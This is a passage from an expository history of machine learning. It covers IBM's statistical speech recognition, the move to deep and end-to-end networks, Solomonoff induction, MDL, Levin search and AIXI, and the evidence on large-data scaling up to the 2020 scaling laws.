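An utterance has far too many paths to list, so the algorithm sweeps forward through the recording, adding up the probability of all partial paths into each state, then sweeps backward from the end and combines the two sets of sums. For this family of models, that solves the credit-assignment problem Minsky had described in 1961. The goal is to make the recordings as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising log loss on them. Like gradient descent, the method can settle on a solution that is only locally best.

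IBM's system recognised speech by joining models of individual sounds into words, using a pronunciation dictionary, and joining the words into sentences. It searched for the most probable path much as Dragon had. Jelinek acknowledged that this search was not optimal, because the most probable single path might not belong to the most probable string of words.

### Counting the parameters

IBM's first test sentences, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol," came from an artificial grammar, so the team knew P(*W*) exactly. Around 1978 the team moved on to sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. To make the task easier, they had speakers pause between words and trained a separate acoustic model for each speaker. They named the system Tangora, after a champion typist. They had promised management that it would run in roughly real time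 by 1984.

Nobody knew P(*W*) for ordinary English. The linguist Stan Petrick told the group not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar", but he never made one. Another colleague, John Cocke, suggested *trigrams*, which the group used instead. A trigram model assumes that the probability of each word depends only on the two words before it.

With 5,000 words there are 5,000³, or 125 billion, possible trigrams, each with its own probability. A training text of a million words can contain at most a million different ones. Nearly all the counts are therefore zero, and a model built on raw proportions would treat any sentence with a new trigram as impossible. IBM's first remedy was *linear interpolation*:

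P(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) = λ₃ *f*(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) + λ₂ *f*(*w*₃ | *w*₂) + λ₁ *f*(*w*₃).

Each *f* is a proportion in the training text, and the λs are weights that sum to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a trigram never occurred in the training text, but its last word follows its middle word 10% of the time and makes up 0.1% of all text, the estimate is 0 + 0.03 + 0.0001, or about 3%. The formula averages three predictors, much as a Bayesian mixture does, except that IBM chose the weights to fit data instead of deriving them from a prior.

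Sounds raised the same difficulty. People pronounce a *phone*, a basic unit of speech, differently depending on its neighbours, so the "a" of "table" needs a model for when it falls between a "t" and a "b". IBM used about 50 phones, which gives 50³, or 125,000, of these *triphones*. Even one set of probabilities per triphone, covering the 200 acoustic symbols, would require 25 million numbers. Jelinek called 125,000 models "intolerable", and the team used decision trees to group contexts that affect a phone in similar ways. Each tree sorts contexts by a series of questions, such as whether the preceding sound is nasal, and contexts that end up on the same branch share their parameters.

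These models were large for their time, but nobody fitted 125 billion free parameters. Much of the skill was in deciding which cases should share evidence, and IBM supplied this inductive bias through interpolation and decision trees.

### What happened to grammar

Jelinek's group never thought that trigrams were a good account of English. They were "sure" that a suitable grammar would do better, and they spent years looking for one. Using the parts of speech of the preceding words did not help. Language models based on decision trees helped, but not enough to justify the complication. In 1987 the group commissioned a large collection of hand-parsed sentences from Lancaster University to learn a grammar from statistically. This led to a new parser and a standard way to score parsers, but Jelinek reports no gain for speech recognition.

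The remark most often attributed to Jelinek, repeated in Inventaire's *Frederick Jelinek*, is "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up". His own account is milder. The system always used phones and a pronunciation dictionary, both drawn from the study of language, and he wrote in 2009 that the field added linguists' knowledge "wherever it fits". The main failure was the attempt to improve on word counts with explicit sentence structure.

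Former ARPA contractors later adopted the statistical approach. Bolt Beranek and Newman, whose rule-based system had misinterpreted 56% of its test sentences in 1976, went on to work on incorporating phonetic knowledge into hidden Markov models. SRI International's *75 Years of Innovation* credits hidden Markov models for the success of SRI's DECIPHER recogniser in the 1980s. Carnegie-Mellon's Sphinx-I (1987) could recognise speech from people it had not been trained on, which Huang and colleagues attribute to training on many speakers.

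Liberman considers Jelinek's way of testing more important than any of his algorithms. IBM compared methods on fixed training and test sets and scored them automatically, which made the work an experiment in Pierce's sense. From 1986, DARPA required all the groups it funded to test this way. Many researchers complained that the constant testing felt like being back in kindergarten. But small improvements now accumulated, because everyone could see which ones were real.

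### Science or curve fitting

Critics doubted that any of this explained speech. In 1957 Chomsky had argued that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse had presumably never occurred in English, so any statistical model would rule out both equally, though only the first is grammatical. That is true of models that use raw proportions, which give both sentences a probability of zero, but not of models that smooth their counts and group similar words. These can give a common pattern, such as an adjective before a noun, a higher probability even when the particular pair is new.

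The IBM group applied its formula to translation by looking for the English sentence *E* that maximises P(*F* | *E*) P(*E*) for a French sentence *F*. An anonymous conference reviewer replied in 1988 that "the crude force of computers is not science".

The fullest version of this criticism came from a National Academy of Sciences colloquium in 1993. Supporters of hidden Markov models there spoke of a "paradigm shift". They held that the best systems made only about ten times as many errors as people, and that recognisers with human-like performance would look much like the current ones. Levinson, who had co-written an introduction to the method in 1983, disagreed on both points in *Speech Recognition Technology*. He compared the method to Ptolemy's astronomy, which placed the earth at the centre and added circles upon circles (epicycles) until the planets' predicted positions came out right.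 For a time this gave better predictions than the cruder sun-centred theory, but it did not explain the forces that move planets. Levinson thought meaning was to speech what force was to astronomy, and that a machine that extracted the meaning would get the words as a by-product. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989) had gone further, calling transcription "arguably impossible" without some understanding of the message.

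"Curve fitting" can mean overfitting, or it can mean predicting well with a false description of the subject. The shared test sets checked for overfitting, and the models passed. The critics had a point about the second meaning. In *Speech Recognition*, an assessment from the late 1980s, Bridle notes that the usual models treat successive slices of sound within a state as independent of one another and ignore most of what speech scientists consider important. He adds that maximising the probability of the data is the right goal only if the model has the right form.

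Huang and colleagues answer that one can use a hidden Markov model without believing that language is a Markov process. If something in the past matters, they say, the designer should add states that record it. This is a fair defence, but it leaves little theory in the model. With enough states, the model rules out very little, and nearly all its content comes from the designer's choice of states and from the data.

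Levinson was right that machines were still far from human performance. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, reported remarkable progress over ten years but found that machines were still significantly worse than people and that even slight noise severely reduced their performance. Levinson expected human-level recognition to take 40 to 50 years and to require a new science of meaning.

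### Deep networks

The next large improvement came from neural networks. Bridle had suggested that a network might supply the probabilities of the hidden states directly, and predicted that the next generation of recognisers would combine neural networks with hidden Markov models. Researchers built such hybrids in the early 1990s, but hidden Markov models with simpler statistics for the sounds remained standard until about 2010.

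Deng (2014), in *Industrial Impact of Deep Learning*, describes the change as he saw it at Microsoft. He had spent years on models that represented how the vocal tract moves from one sound to the next. They were easy to interpret and did well in tests, but they recognized speech too slowly for a product, which he calls "very frustrating". In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton, a leading researcher on neural networks, came to work with the group. They tried a deep network that looked at a window of sound and estimated which hidden state had produced it. Deng calls its main design choices "kluges". One was to keep ignoring most of the speech dynamics that his own models had captured and use a wider window instead.

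| Task | Training speech | Best earlier system | Deep network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones in read sentences (TIMIT) | 3 hours | 24.8% | 23.4% | 6% |
| Voice search, whole queries | 24 to 48 hours | 36.2% | 30.1% | 17% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard), words | 309 hours | 23.6% | 15.8% | 33% |

The last column is calculated from Deng's error rates. The advantage grew with the amount of data, as he stresses, but the tasks also differed and the team was improving its networks between 2009 and 2011, so more data may not explain all of the growth. The Switchboard network had seven layers of 2,048 units, with about 25 million parameters in the connections between those layers alone.

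The network replaced only one part of the recogniser. The hidden Markov model, the search and the language model stayed. The network's 1,000 to 30,000 outputs represented the same kind of context-dependent states that IBM had grouped with decision trees. But the network could also learn features that engineers had previously designed, and Huang and colleagues describe researchers going back to simpler representations of sound to let it do so. Samuel and Rosenblatt had lacked a way to learn features. *Backpropagation*, which efficiently calculates the slopes that gradient descent needs in every layer, had since made it possible, and graphics processors made it fast enough.

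By 2014 the Switchboard error rate had fallen to 10.4%, less than half that of the best earlier system, still with 309 hours of training speech. Better networks and training methods therefore mattered as well as more data.

In the mid-2010s, researchers began to remove the rest of the structure. An *end-to-end* model is a single network that turns sound into text without phones, a pronunciation dictionary or a hidden Markov model. It estimates P(*W* | *A*) directly, so it does not need IBM's division into two models, although many systems still add a separate language model. In 2017 Microsoft reported a Switchboard error rate of 5.1%, about the level of professional transcribers. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings, about 2,200 times as much speech as the 309-hour set.

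In 2026, phones and meeting software routinely transcribe clear speech in widely spoken languages, and leading chatbots accept speech directly. Overlapping voices, heavy noise and languages with few recordings are still harder. Systems reached human-level transcription on a standard test much sooner than Levinson had forecast, and without the new science of meaning he thought necessary. His opponents were wrong too, since the systems that achieved this have moved steadily away from the hidden Markov models of 1993.

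### What speech recognition settled

Sutton uses this history in *The Bitter Lesson*, and it is strong evidence against writing knowledge in by hand. Newell's advice to add more kinds of knowledge led to Hearsay-II, which a simpler design immediately outperformed. Adding grammar to the trigrams then helped little, and the detailed models of the vocal tract performed worse than a network that left out most of what they represented.

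Speech recognition is weaker evidence on whether to start from a principle or from a large tunable model, because IBM did both. Bayes' rule fixed the structure of the recogniser, and data fixed the parameters. Supporters of a general method can point out that the same formula worked for translation once the group relabelled its variables, and that Huang and colleagues credit Dragon, Harpy and Sphinx to "a single, relatively simple modeling principle". Supporters of large trained models can reply that the formula stayed the same for decades while error rates fell, so something else must have produced the gains. Huang and colleagues also say that for most real applications nothing beats a massive collection of text that matches the task. End-to-end models strengthen this reply, because they drop the formula's split between acoustic and language models and keep only training on log loss.

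Pierce was right that recognisers needed a great deal of knowledge about what people are likely to say, but his conclusion has held up less well, because they could get much of that knowledge by counting words. Bayes' rule requires a value for P(*W*) but doesn't specify what it should be for a sentence that nobody has said before. IBM estimated it with trigram counts and interpolation weights, which worked for office correspondence but had no deeper justification. Solomonoff had already offered a general answer in 1960 with a prior based on program length.

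## The case for a single general method of induction

IBM estimated the prior probability of a sentence by counting words. Solomonoff's theory assigns a prior probability to any data that a computer can store, without a separate model for each subject. Its supporters think that it solves the problem of learning in principle, and that practical methods should try to approximate the solution. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) calls it "a kind of grand unified theory of inductive inference". *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) suggests that the problem of formalising optimal induction is solved. Much of the later theory came from IDSIA, a Swiss research institute where Shane Legg was Marcus Hutter's doctoral student and Jürgen Schmidhuber also worked. Legg later co-founded DeepMind.

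Solomonoff's theory is appealing partly because it reconciles two old pieces of advice. Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, trace one to Epicurus, who wanted to keep every explanation that fits the facts, and the other to William of Ockham, who wanted to keep only the simplest. Solomonoff keeps them all but gives the simpler ones more weight, and uses Bayes' rule to update the weights as data arrive.

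Li and Vitányi also show why simplicity might help with prediction. Suppose an unknown device accepts strings of 1, 3, 5 and 9 zeros and rejects strings of 0, 2 and 6. A model that only lists these cases fits perfectly but gives no basis for predicting what the device will do with seven zeros. The smallest model that fits has two states and accepts any odd number of zeros, so it predicts that the device will accept seven.

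### A probability for any sequence

Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it random bits from coin tosses. It will usually print nothing, or nothing of interest, but now and then its output will begin with the data *x* that somebody has observed. Solomonoff's probability for *x* is the chance of this happening. Since a given program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ,

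M(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

To avoid counting the same program twice, the sum includes only what Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, calls minimal codes, which no longer produce *x* if they lose their last bit. Prediction is then a matter of conditioning, or dividing one such probability by another:

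M(next symbol is 0, given *x*) = M(*x*0) / M(*x*).

Nobody can add up all the programs, but two are enough to show how the method works. For the earlier sequence 0101010101, suppose the program "alternate" is 5 bits long. Suppose "fair coin" is a 2-bit instruction to copy out whatever random bits come next, so it needs ten more bits to print any particular ten symbols.

| Program | Prior weight | Probability it gives the ten symbols | Weight afterwards |
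|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 2⁻⁵ | 1 | 2⁻⁵ |
| Fair coin | 2⁻² | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹² |

The odds are now 2⁷ to 1, or 128 to 1, in favour of alternation. If the source is a coin, the probability that the next digit is 0 is still 1/2, so the combined probability of a 0 is (128 × 1 + 1 × 1/2) / 129, or about 0.996.

The coin starts with 8 times the weight of "alternate". Each symbol that fits the pattern doubles the odds on "alternate", so the two programs have equal weight after three symbols, and the mixture then gives the expected fourth symbol a probability of 0.75. If the eleventh symbol were a 1, "alternate" would be ruled out, leaving all the weight on the coin. In the full sum, some of that weight would go to more elaborate programs, such as "alternate ten times and then print 1s".

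The 5 and the 2 are invented for this example, but a real computer's instruction set would determine them. In the earlier mixture for the same sequence, by contrast, the reasoner simply chose to put half the weight on strict alternation.

Solomonoff describes an equivalent form of the method that averages the forecasts of all prediction methods. Each prediction method's weight is the chance that a random program describes it, multiplied by the probability it gave to past data. A prediction method μ starts with a weight of roughly 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of its shortest description on the chosen computer.

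### What the mixture guarantees

The central result takes two lines to prove. Let ξ be any Bayesian mixture, and let one of its members, μ, have the prior weight *w*. The probability ξ(*x*) is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of the terms is *w* × μ(*x*). Therefore

ξ(*x*) ≥ *w* × μ(*x*), and so −log ξ(*x*) ≤ −log μ(*x*) + log(1/*w*).

The second inequality has the mixture's total log loss on the left and μ's total log loss plus a constant on the right. The mixture's *regret*, meaning its extra loss compared with μ, is therefore at most log(1/*w*) on every sequence, whatever its length or source. In the example, "alternate" has a weight of 2⁻⁵ and loses nothing on the ten symbols, so the mixture can lose at most 5 bits. The two programs alone bring the loss down to 4.99 bits.

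This bound is also useful for ordinary mixtures. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, imagines averaging the forecasts of 1,000 commercial stock-market programs without knowing which is any good. With equal weights, log₂ 1,000 is about 10, so the average never falls more than about 10 bits behind the best program, even over decades of daily forecasts. For Solomonoff's mixture the bound is K(μ) bits, so if a predictor takes 10,000 bits to describe, the mixture loses at most 10,000 bits to it in total, or 0.01 bits per symbol over a million symbols.

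A second bound applies when the data really come from some computable source μ. Solomonoff proved that

the expected total of (M's probability of a 1 − μ's probability of a 1)² ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.35 K(μ),

where the total runs over all predictions, without end. This follows from the regret bound. If the mixture's extra log loss is at most K(μ) bits on every sequence, its average extra loss is too, and K(μ) bits is K(μ) ln 2 in natural logarithms. At each step, the expected extra loss is at least twice the squared gap between the two probabilities. The squared gaps therefore add up to no more than half of K(μ) ln 2. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the total is at most about 35, so the expected number of forecasts that miss the true probability by more than 0.1 is below 3,500, however long the sequence runs.

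*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives a version of the bound that holds even when the data do not come from a member of the mixture. This bound is the penalty for some member's weight plus a measure of how far that member is from the truth. If a mixture keeps predicting badly, none of its members is a good model.

All this assumes only that some computer program could calculate the probabilities behind the data. Schmidhuber points out that much of statistical learning theory needs the far stronger assumption that observations are independent. He adds that if even the weaker assumption failed, nobody could formally specify the environment, let alone write reasonable scientific papers about it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the general theory of induction to set theory in mathematics, as each is a single framework that can express every problem in its field.

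### The choice of computer

The length of an object's shortest program depends on the computer, but the *invariance theorem* limits the difference. Any universal computer A can run programs written for another computer B if it first reads a translator. If the translator takes *c* bits, no object's shortest program on A is more than *c* bits longer than its shortest program on B. Likewise, when the computers are used for prediction, A's total log loss is at most *c* bits more than B's. Because *c* doesn't depend on the data, the difference per symbol between two fixed computers approaches zero as a sequence grows. The two may still disagree on a short sequence, and critics object that *c* can be arbitrarily large.

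Solomonoff considered this freedom useful because prior knowledge enters through the choice of computer. He says a human infant is born with expectations about its surroundings, such as that there will be air to breathe, and revises them with experience. Similarly, after a machine has solved one problem, its designer can switch to a reference computer on which programs like the successful one are shorter, so that the machine starts the next problem with what it learned from the last.

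*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) turns this idea into a theory of training. Solomonoff's method predicts one long sequence, whereas language models learn from huge collections of separate documents. Joining the documents end to end would add information that isn't in any of them, such as alphabetical order. Young's method instead gives a prior weight to every universal computer and, after each document, multiplies each computer's weight by the probability it gave to that document. The two-line proof above then applies to the whole collection. The method's total loss exceeds that of the documents' true source by at most log(1/*w*), where *w* is the source's prior weight, so the average extra loss per document shrinks to zero as the collection grows.

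Young also proves that every predictor built this way is identical to Solomonoff's own predictor on some universal computer. The method is therefore no more powerful than the original, but it describes ideal training on a data set, which Solomonoff's version did not do naturally. Like the original, it is incomputable, and the paper reports no experiments.

### Keeping only the best explanation

*Minimum description length* (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, replaces the infinite mixture with a single model. It chooses the model that minimises

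bits to describe the model + bits to encode the data using the model.

*Minimum message length*, which Wallace and Boulton introduced in 1968, is a close relative that also keeps only the best model.

In the ten-symbol example, "alternate" takes 5 + 0 = 5 bits and "fair coin" takes 2 + 10 = 12. MDL therefore chooses alternation and predicts with certainty that the next symbol is 0, while the mixture gave that a probability of 0.996. After only three symbols, each program takes 5 bits, so MDL doesn't favor either, but the mixture still gives a sensible probability of 0.75 that the alternation continues.

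The first term protects against overfitting. Li and Vitányi consider a curve drawn through *n* measured points. A polynomial of degree *n* − 1 can pass through all of them exactly, including their measurement errors, but it will probably predict the next point badly. Its *n* coefficients also take about as many bits as the points, so a smoother curve with a list of small corrections usually gives a shorter total description. If all candidate models take the same number of bits to describe, the first term doesn't affect the choice, and the rule is to choose the model that makes the data most probable. IBM's training algorithm was designed to do this, so it is a special case of the general theory. Li and Vitányi argue that several other standard principles of statistics are also computable approximations to Solomonoff's method.

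Solomonoff accepted minimum description length (MDL) as an approximation when one model is much better than the rest. When several are close, he thought MDL put too much confidence in the best one. His main reason for keeping the others was that the best model for past problems often fails on new ones, and scientists build new theories from parts of failed ones.

Schmidhuber objects instead that anyone using MDL must first choose a class of models, such as some type of neural network, and a code for describing them. He regards many of these choices as ad hoc. The choice of code can greatly change the number of bits needed. For the labels of the handwritten digits, sending the network's parameters directly took thousands of times as many bits as prequential coding.

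### Searching for programs

MDL gives a way to compare two programs but no way to find a good one. Running every program in order of length doesn't work, because some never stop and no general test can identify them in advance. Leonid Levin's solution, published in 1973, was to ration the computer's time:

1. Set a time limit *T* of one step.
2. Run every program for a share of *T* equal to its prior probability, and check whether it solves the problem.
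3. If none does, double *T* and repeat.

If a program with prior probability *p* solves the problem in *t* steps, including checking the solution, Levin search will finish within a small multiple of *t*/*p* steps. For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, *t*/*p* is about a billion, which takes a modern computer seconds. For a 60-bit program with the same running time, it is about 10²¹, which would take more than 30,000 years at a billion steps per second. The method also needs a quick way to check proposed solutions, as there is for a maze or an equation.

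Theorists call Levin search optimal because, for a given kind of problem, its running time grows with problem size no faster than the best program's, apart from a constant factor of about 1/*p*. Hutter later reduced the factor to barely more than 1, but his method first searches through mathematical proofs, which adds a fixed amount of running time that may be just as enormous. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber quotes Levin acknowledging that such constants can be finite in theory but too large in practice.

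Solomonoff proposed to raise *p* by learning from earlier problems. His system would compress the programs that had solved them and use the compressor's statistics to guess the next program. If a solution has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and each test takes a microsecond, the search takes over 300 years. A compressor that halves the solution's code length raises its probability to 10⁻⁸, which cuts the search to 100 seconds. Most of his plan was about *training sequences*, which are series of problems that get harder in small steps. He had worked mainly on elementary algebra and thought his techniques were adequate for designing a machine with general intelligence, but the paper does not present one.

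Schmidhuber built a system of this kind, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS). It permanently stores each successful program, which later programs can call, or copy and edit. For each new task, OOPS spends half its time extending the latest successful program and half trying fresh ones. A program can also redirect the search while it is running by changing the probabilities of the instructions that come after it.

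Schmidhuber ran OOPS on 60 tasks in a row, using an ordinary PC and a programming language of 73 instructions. The first 30 tasks were to print *n* 1s followed by *n* 2s, for *n* from 1 to 30. For the first few values, OOPS found clumsy programs that it had to lengthen each time. At *n* = 6, after about 0.3 days, it found a short program that called itself and worked for every *n*.

The other 30 tasks were versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. About three days into the run, OOPS found a ten-instruction program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. It used the program for up to 30 disks, and the 30-disk puzzle takes over a billion moves. Planning programs of the time, which searched through moves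 instead of programs, tended to fail above 15 disks.

Solving the earlier tasks helped OOPS find the Hanoi program. The program's first three instructions raise the probabilities of instructions from the 1s-and-2s program, which made the rest of the Hanoi program about 1,000 times easier to find. Without the earlier tasks, OOPS got no further than three disks in a week.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that he gave the system a lot of help. The language had special instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of the pegs, he made these instructions more probable, and he chose the first set of tasks to teach the system about programs that call themselves. Even with this help, the run took four days and tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs to find ten instructions whose combined probability was about one in ten billion. Another ten instructions at the same odds would have multiplied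 the search time by ten billion. The experiment shows that one search procedure can carry knowledge from one kind of task to another, but the search soon becomes impractical unless nearly all of the next solution is already probable.

A prior can also take running time into account. Solomonoff's weights depend only on a program's length, so a short program that runs for a trillion years counts as simple. Schmidhuber's *Speed Prior* favours data that a computer can produce quickly. All the data that take longer than time *t* to compute together have a probability of at most about 1/*t*. This makes the predictions computable to any chosen accuracy, but it requires the much stronger assumption that a deterministic process with limited resources generates the data. Schmidhuber applied this to the universe and concluded that apparent randomness in physics must come from a fast hidden program,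 and that large quantum computers will not work well.

### From prediction to action

A forecaster of the weather doesn't change it, but a chess player's moves affect what happens next. Around 2000, Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to such cases with a theoretical agent called AIXI. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. After a history *h*, with *m* steps to go, the best total reward it can expect is

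V(*h*, *m*) = the maximum over actions *a* of Σ ξ(*o*, *r* | *h*, *a*) × [*r* + V(*h*′, *m* − 1)],

where the sum runs over every possible observation and reward, *h*′ is the history extended by *a*, *o* and *r*, and V is zero when no steps remain. AIXI takes the action that achieves the maximum. The probabilities ξ come from Solomonoff's mixture, which now covers all programs that could be simulating the agent's surroundings.

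The formula gives the agent a reason to gather information without any special rule for curiosity. In a standard test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the gold door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the right answer 85% of the time. An agent that knows these rules and opens a door at random can expect to lose 45 points. If it listens once and opens the door that sounds safe, it can still expect to lose 6.5 on that choice. If it hears the same answer twice, it is 97% sure and can expect to gain about 6.7 by opening the door, so listening is worth the small penalty.

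Hutter proved that AIXI's average reward approaches the best possible in every class of environments where any general agent can achieve this. He also proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in all environments and better in some. These guarantees are weaker than those for prediction. Legg notes that in some settings researchers have proved it impossible to guarantee that AIXI will learn quickly.

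Veness and colleagues built the first practical agent based directly on AIXI by simplifying both parts of the formula. For planning, the agent uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates hundreds or thousands of futures and concentrates on the promising ones, rather than examining every possible future.

For prediction, the agent replaces the set of all programs with *context trees*. A context tree checks the most recent bits one by one until it reaches a leaf, which holds a smoothed count of the bits that came next. The two-parameter model of alternating symbols is a context tree that checks one bit. *Context-tree weighting* computes the exact Bayesian average over all trees up to a chosen depth, with more weight on smaller trees. At every branching point, it combines the possibility that earlier bits don't matter with the possibility that the next bit back does. Each new bit changes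 the counts along only one path, so the work grows with the depth of the trees rather than their number, which is far larger.

The table shows the agent's average reward per step and what it needed to play almost optimally.

| Task | Average reward | Steps of experience | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze with no useful observations | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Mouse looking for cheese in a maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
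| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Tiger, with a chair the agent must leave before opening a door | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid with no useful observations | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards, two players) | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

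Each task has its own reward scale. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or just under 0.06. The agent matched or beat two rival general-purpose learners on all these tasks. It also played a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

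The same learning method handled mazes, card games and an arcade game without being told the rules, which is a useful kind of generality. But it needed half a million steps to learn noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random. The team also chose the depth of the trees and the planning distance separately for each task. They made the agent try random actions because the exploration that AIXI's formula calls for took too much computation. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because it would need trees too large to learn from any reasonable amount of experience.

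### Incomputability and cost

The usual objection to Solomonoff's theory is that no computer can calculate M(*x*) exactly. Doing so would require determining which programs will eventually print *x*, and no program can do this in every case. A computer can run more and more programs for longer, and its running total will rise towards the true value, but it can't calculate how large the remaining error is.

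Solomonoff replies that only an incomputable method can be *complete*, meaning able to find any describable regularity in the data. For any computable method, it is possible to construct a sequence that the method always predicts badly, so every computable method misses some patterns. He says approximations are good enough in practice, just as people use fractions close to √2 although no fraction equals it. A salesman with too many cities for anyone to work out the shortest route can still tell which of two routes is shorter. Similarly, a researcher can always tell which of two approximations to M is better, and by how much.

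This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an incomputable ideal must be useless. The ideal explains why regret bounds, MDL and smoothed counting work, and it gives a common scale for comparing very different predictors. It is much less useful to someone who needs a working program. Sterkenburg points out that every computable approximation loses the ideal's completeness. The comparison with √2 also fails, because a person calculating √2 knows how large the remaining error can be. Solomonoff admits that his method has no useful limit of this kind and recommends estimating future errors by testing predictions on held-out data. Users of any other method can do the same.

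Another drawback, identified in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), is that an approximation can keep the ideal's average performance across tasks and still do substantially worse on individual ones. The regret bound is attractive because it protects against failure on every computable source separately, which a good average does not.

The theory also gives little help in deciding what to build with limited computing time. Veness's team had to choose context trees and Schmidhuber had to choose a programming language, and those choices largely determined what their systems could learn. In 2008, Legg wrote that no attempt to scale the theory down had produced an algorithm that mainstream researchers had adopted, and called the results "a mere shadow" of the original. File compression is a partial exception. Solomonoff notes that some of the best programs in a contest to compress 100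 million bytes of Wikipedia predict each symbol from the ones before it, and that most improvements to them came from mixing several such predictors. However, these mixtures combine a few hand-picked methods rather than every possible program.

Schmidhuber worked on both sides of the dispute. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* calls the universal methods a yardstick for any future approach to general AI, but says they are not yet feasible. For practical work he recommends recurrent neural networks, which feed their own earlier states back in as input and can in principle compute anything an ordinary computer can. He describes their possible weights as a continuous space of programs. Gradient descent computes how to change every weight to make the network slightly better, whereas a failed program in Levin search provides no information about what to try next. One recurrent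 network, trained only on strings of *n* a's, *n* b's and *n* c's with *n* up to 10, correctly predicted the possible continuations for *n* up to 1,000 and beyond.

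## The case for large models trained on much data

Program search and context trees became impractical as problems grew. But from about 2000, researchers who worked with text found that crude learners kept improving with more data and did not need to be redesigned.

### A billion words for the same learners

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied a small task that a grammar checker needs. The program is given a sentence with a gap and must choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Nobody has to label the right answers in ordinary text, because the writer has already chosen the word. Language models get their training examples the same way.

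Banko and Brill trained four simple learners, one of them a perceptron, on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. All four were still improving at a billion words, and each tenfold increase in data improved them by roughly the same amount. With naive Bayes, which treats the surrounding words as independent pieces of evidence, accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion. On "among" and "between" it rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. The learners whose size Banko and Brill measured also needed more storage as the data grew. They proposed that the field spend more effort building large data sets and less comparing learners on small ones.

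Their results also show that adding data doesn't always help. When they let the learners label new text themselves, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose to 97.2% before falling to 95.9%, slightly below where it had started, as the number of wrong labels grew. Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, replied that some probabilities, including the frequencies of certain single words, don't stabilize even after a billion words. They concluded that the statistical model still matters.

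By 2009 the largest collections were a thousand times bigger again. Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text, which was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira thought the size of the collection outweighed these faults, because most of what people write consists of things that are individually rare but collectively common, and a training set has to be huge to include them. They gave the example of a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs, which did badly with thousands of photographs to draw on but quite well with millions. By contrast, one project that encoded a chemistry textbook by hand had spent $10,000 per page.

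They told their colleagues to stop acting as if the goal were an elegant theory, but they did not recommend the kind of model that later succeeded. They wanted *nonparametric* models, which keep the data in something like a giant table of phrases and grow as more arrives, instead of parametric models, which summarise the data in a fixed set of numbers. They also distrusted abstract features with no counterpart in ordinary words, which neural networks learn in their inner layers. Large language models are parametric and full of such features. One part of the 2009 advice survives, that a model's capacity should grow with its data. Builders now do this by choosing a bigger network when they have more text.

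### Who can quote Sutton

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton also explains why researchers keep building in human knowledge even though learning and search win in the long run. They tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make built-in knowledge one of the few ways to improve results. Adding it also helps for a while and is satisfying.

He argues throughout against built-in knowledge. He doesn't say that a learner needs billions of parameters, or that gradient descent has to tune them. A supporter of Solomonoff's theory can therefore fairly quote him, since Levin search contains no knowledge of the problem and can use any amount of computation. Supporters of large models quote him too. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, cites the writer Gwern Branwen's description of OpenAI as a company that had bet on "the scaling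 hypothesis", the idea that simple learning algorithms become powerful when they run on large, simple networks with enough computation.

Levin search gains little from cheaper computers, because each instruction added to the solution multiplies the search's running time. By contrast, supporters of large models have had formulas since 2020 for predicting how much a given increase in computation will improve a network.

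### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that encode the vocabulary. They measured each network's log loss on *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. The loss followed a *power law*, meaning that each doubling of the parameters cut it by the same proportion, about 5%, provided that data and computation were plentiful. Ten times as much computation, allocated efficiently, cut the loss by about 11%.

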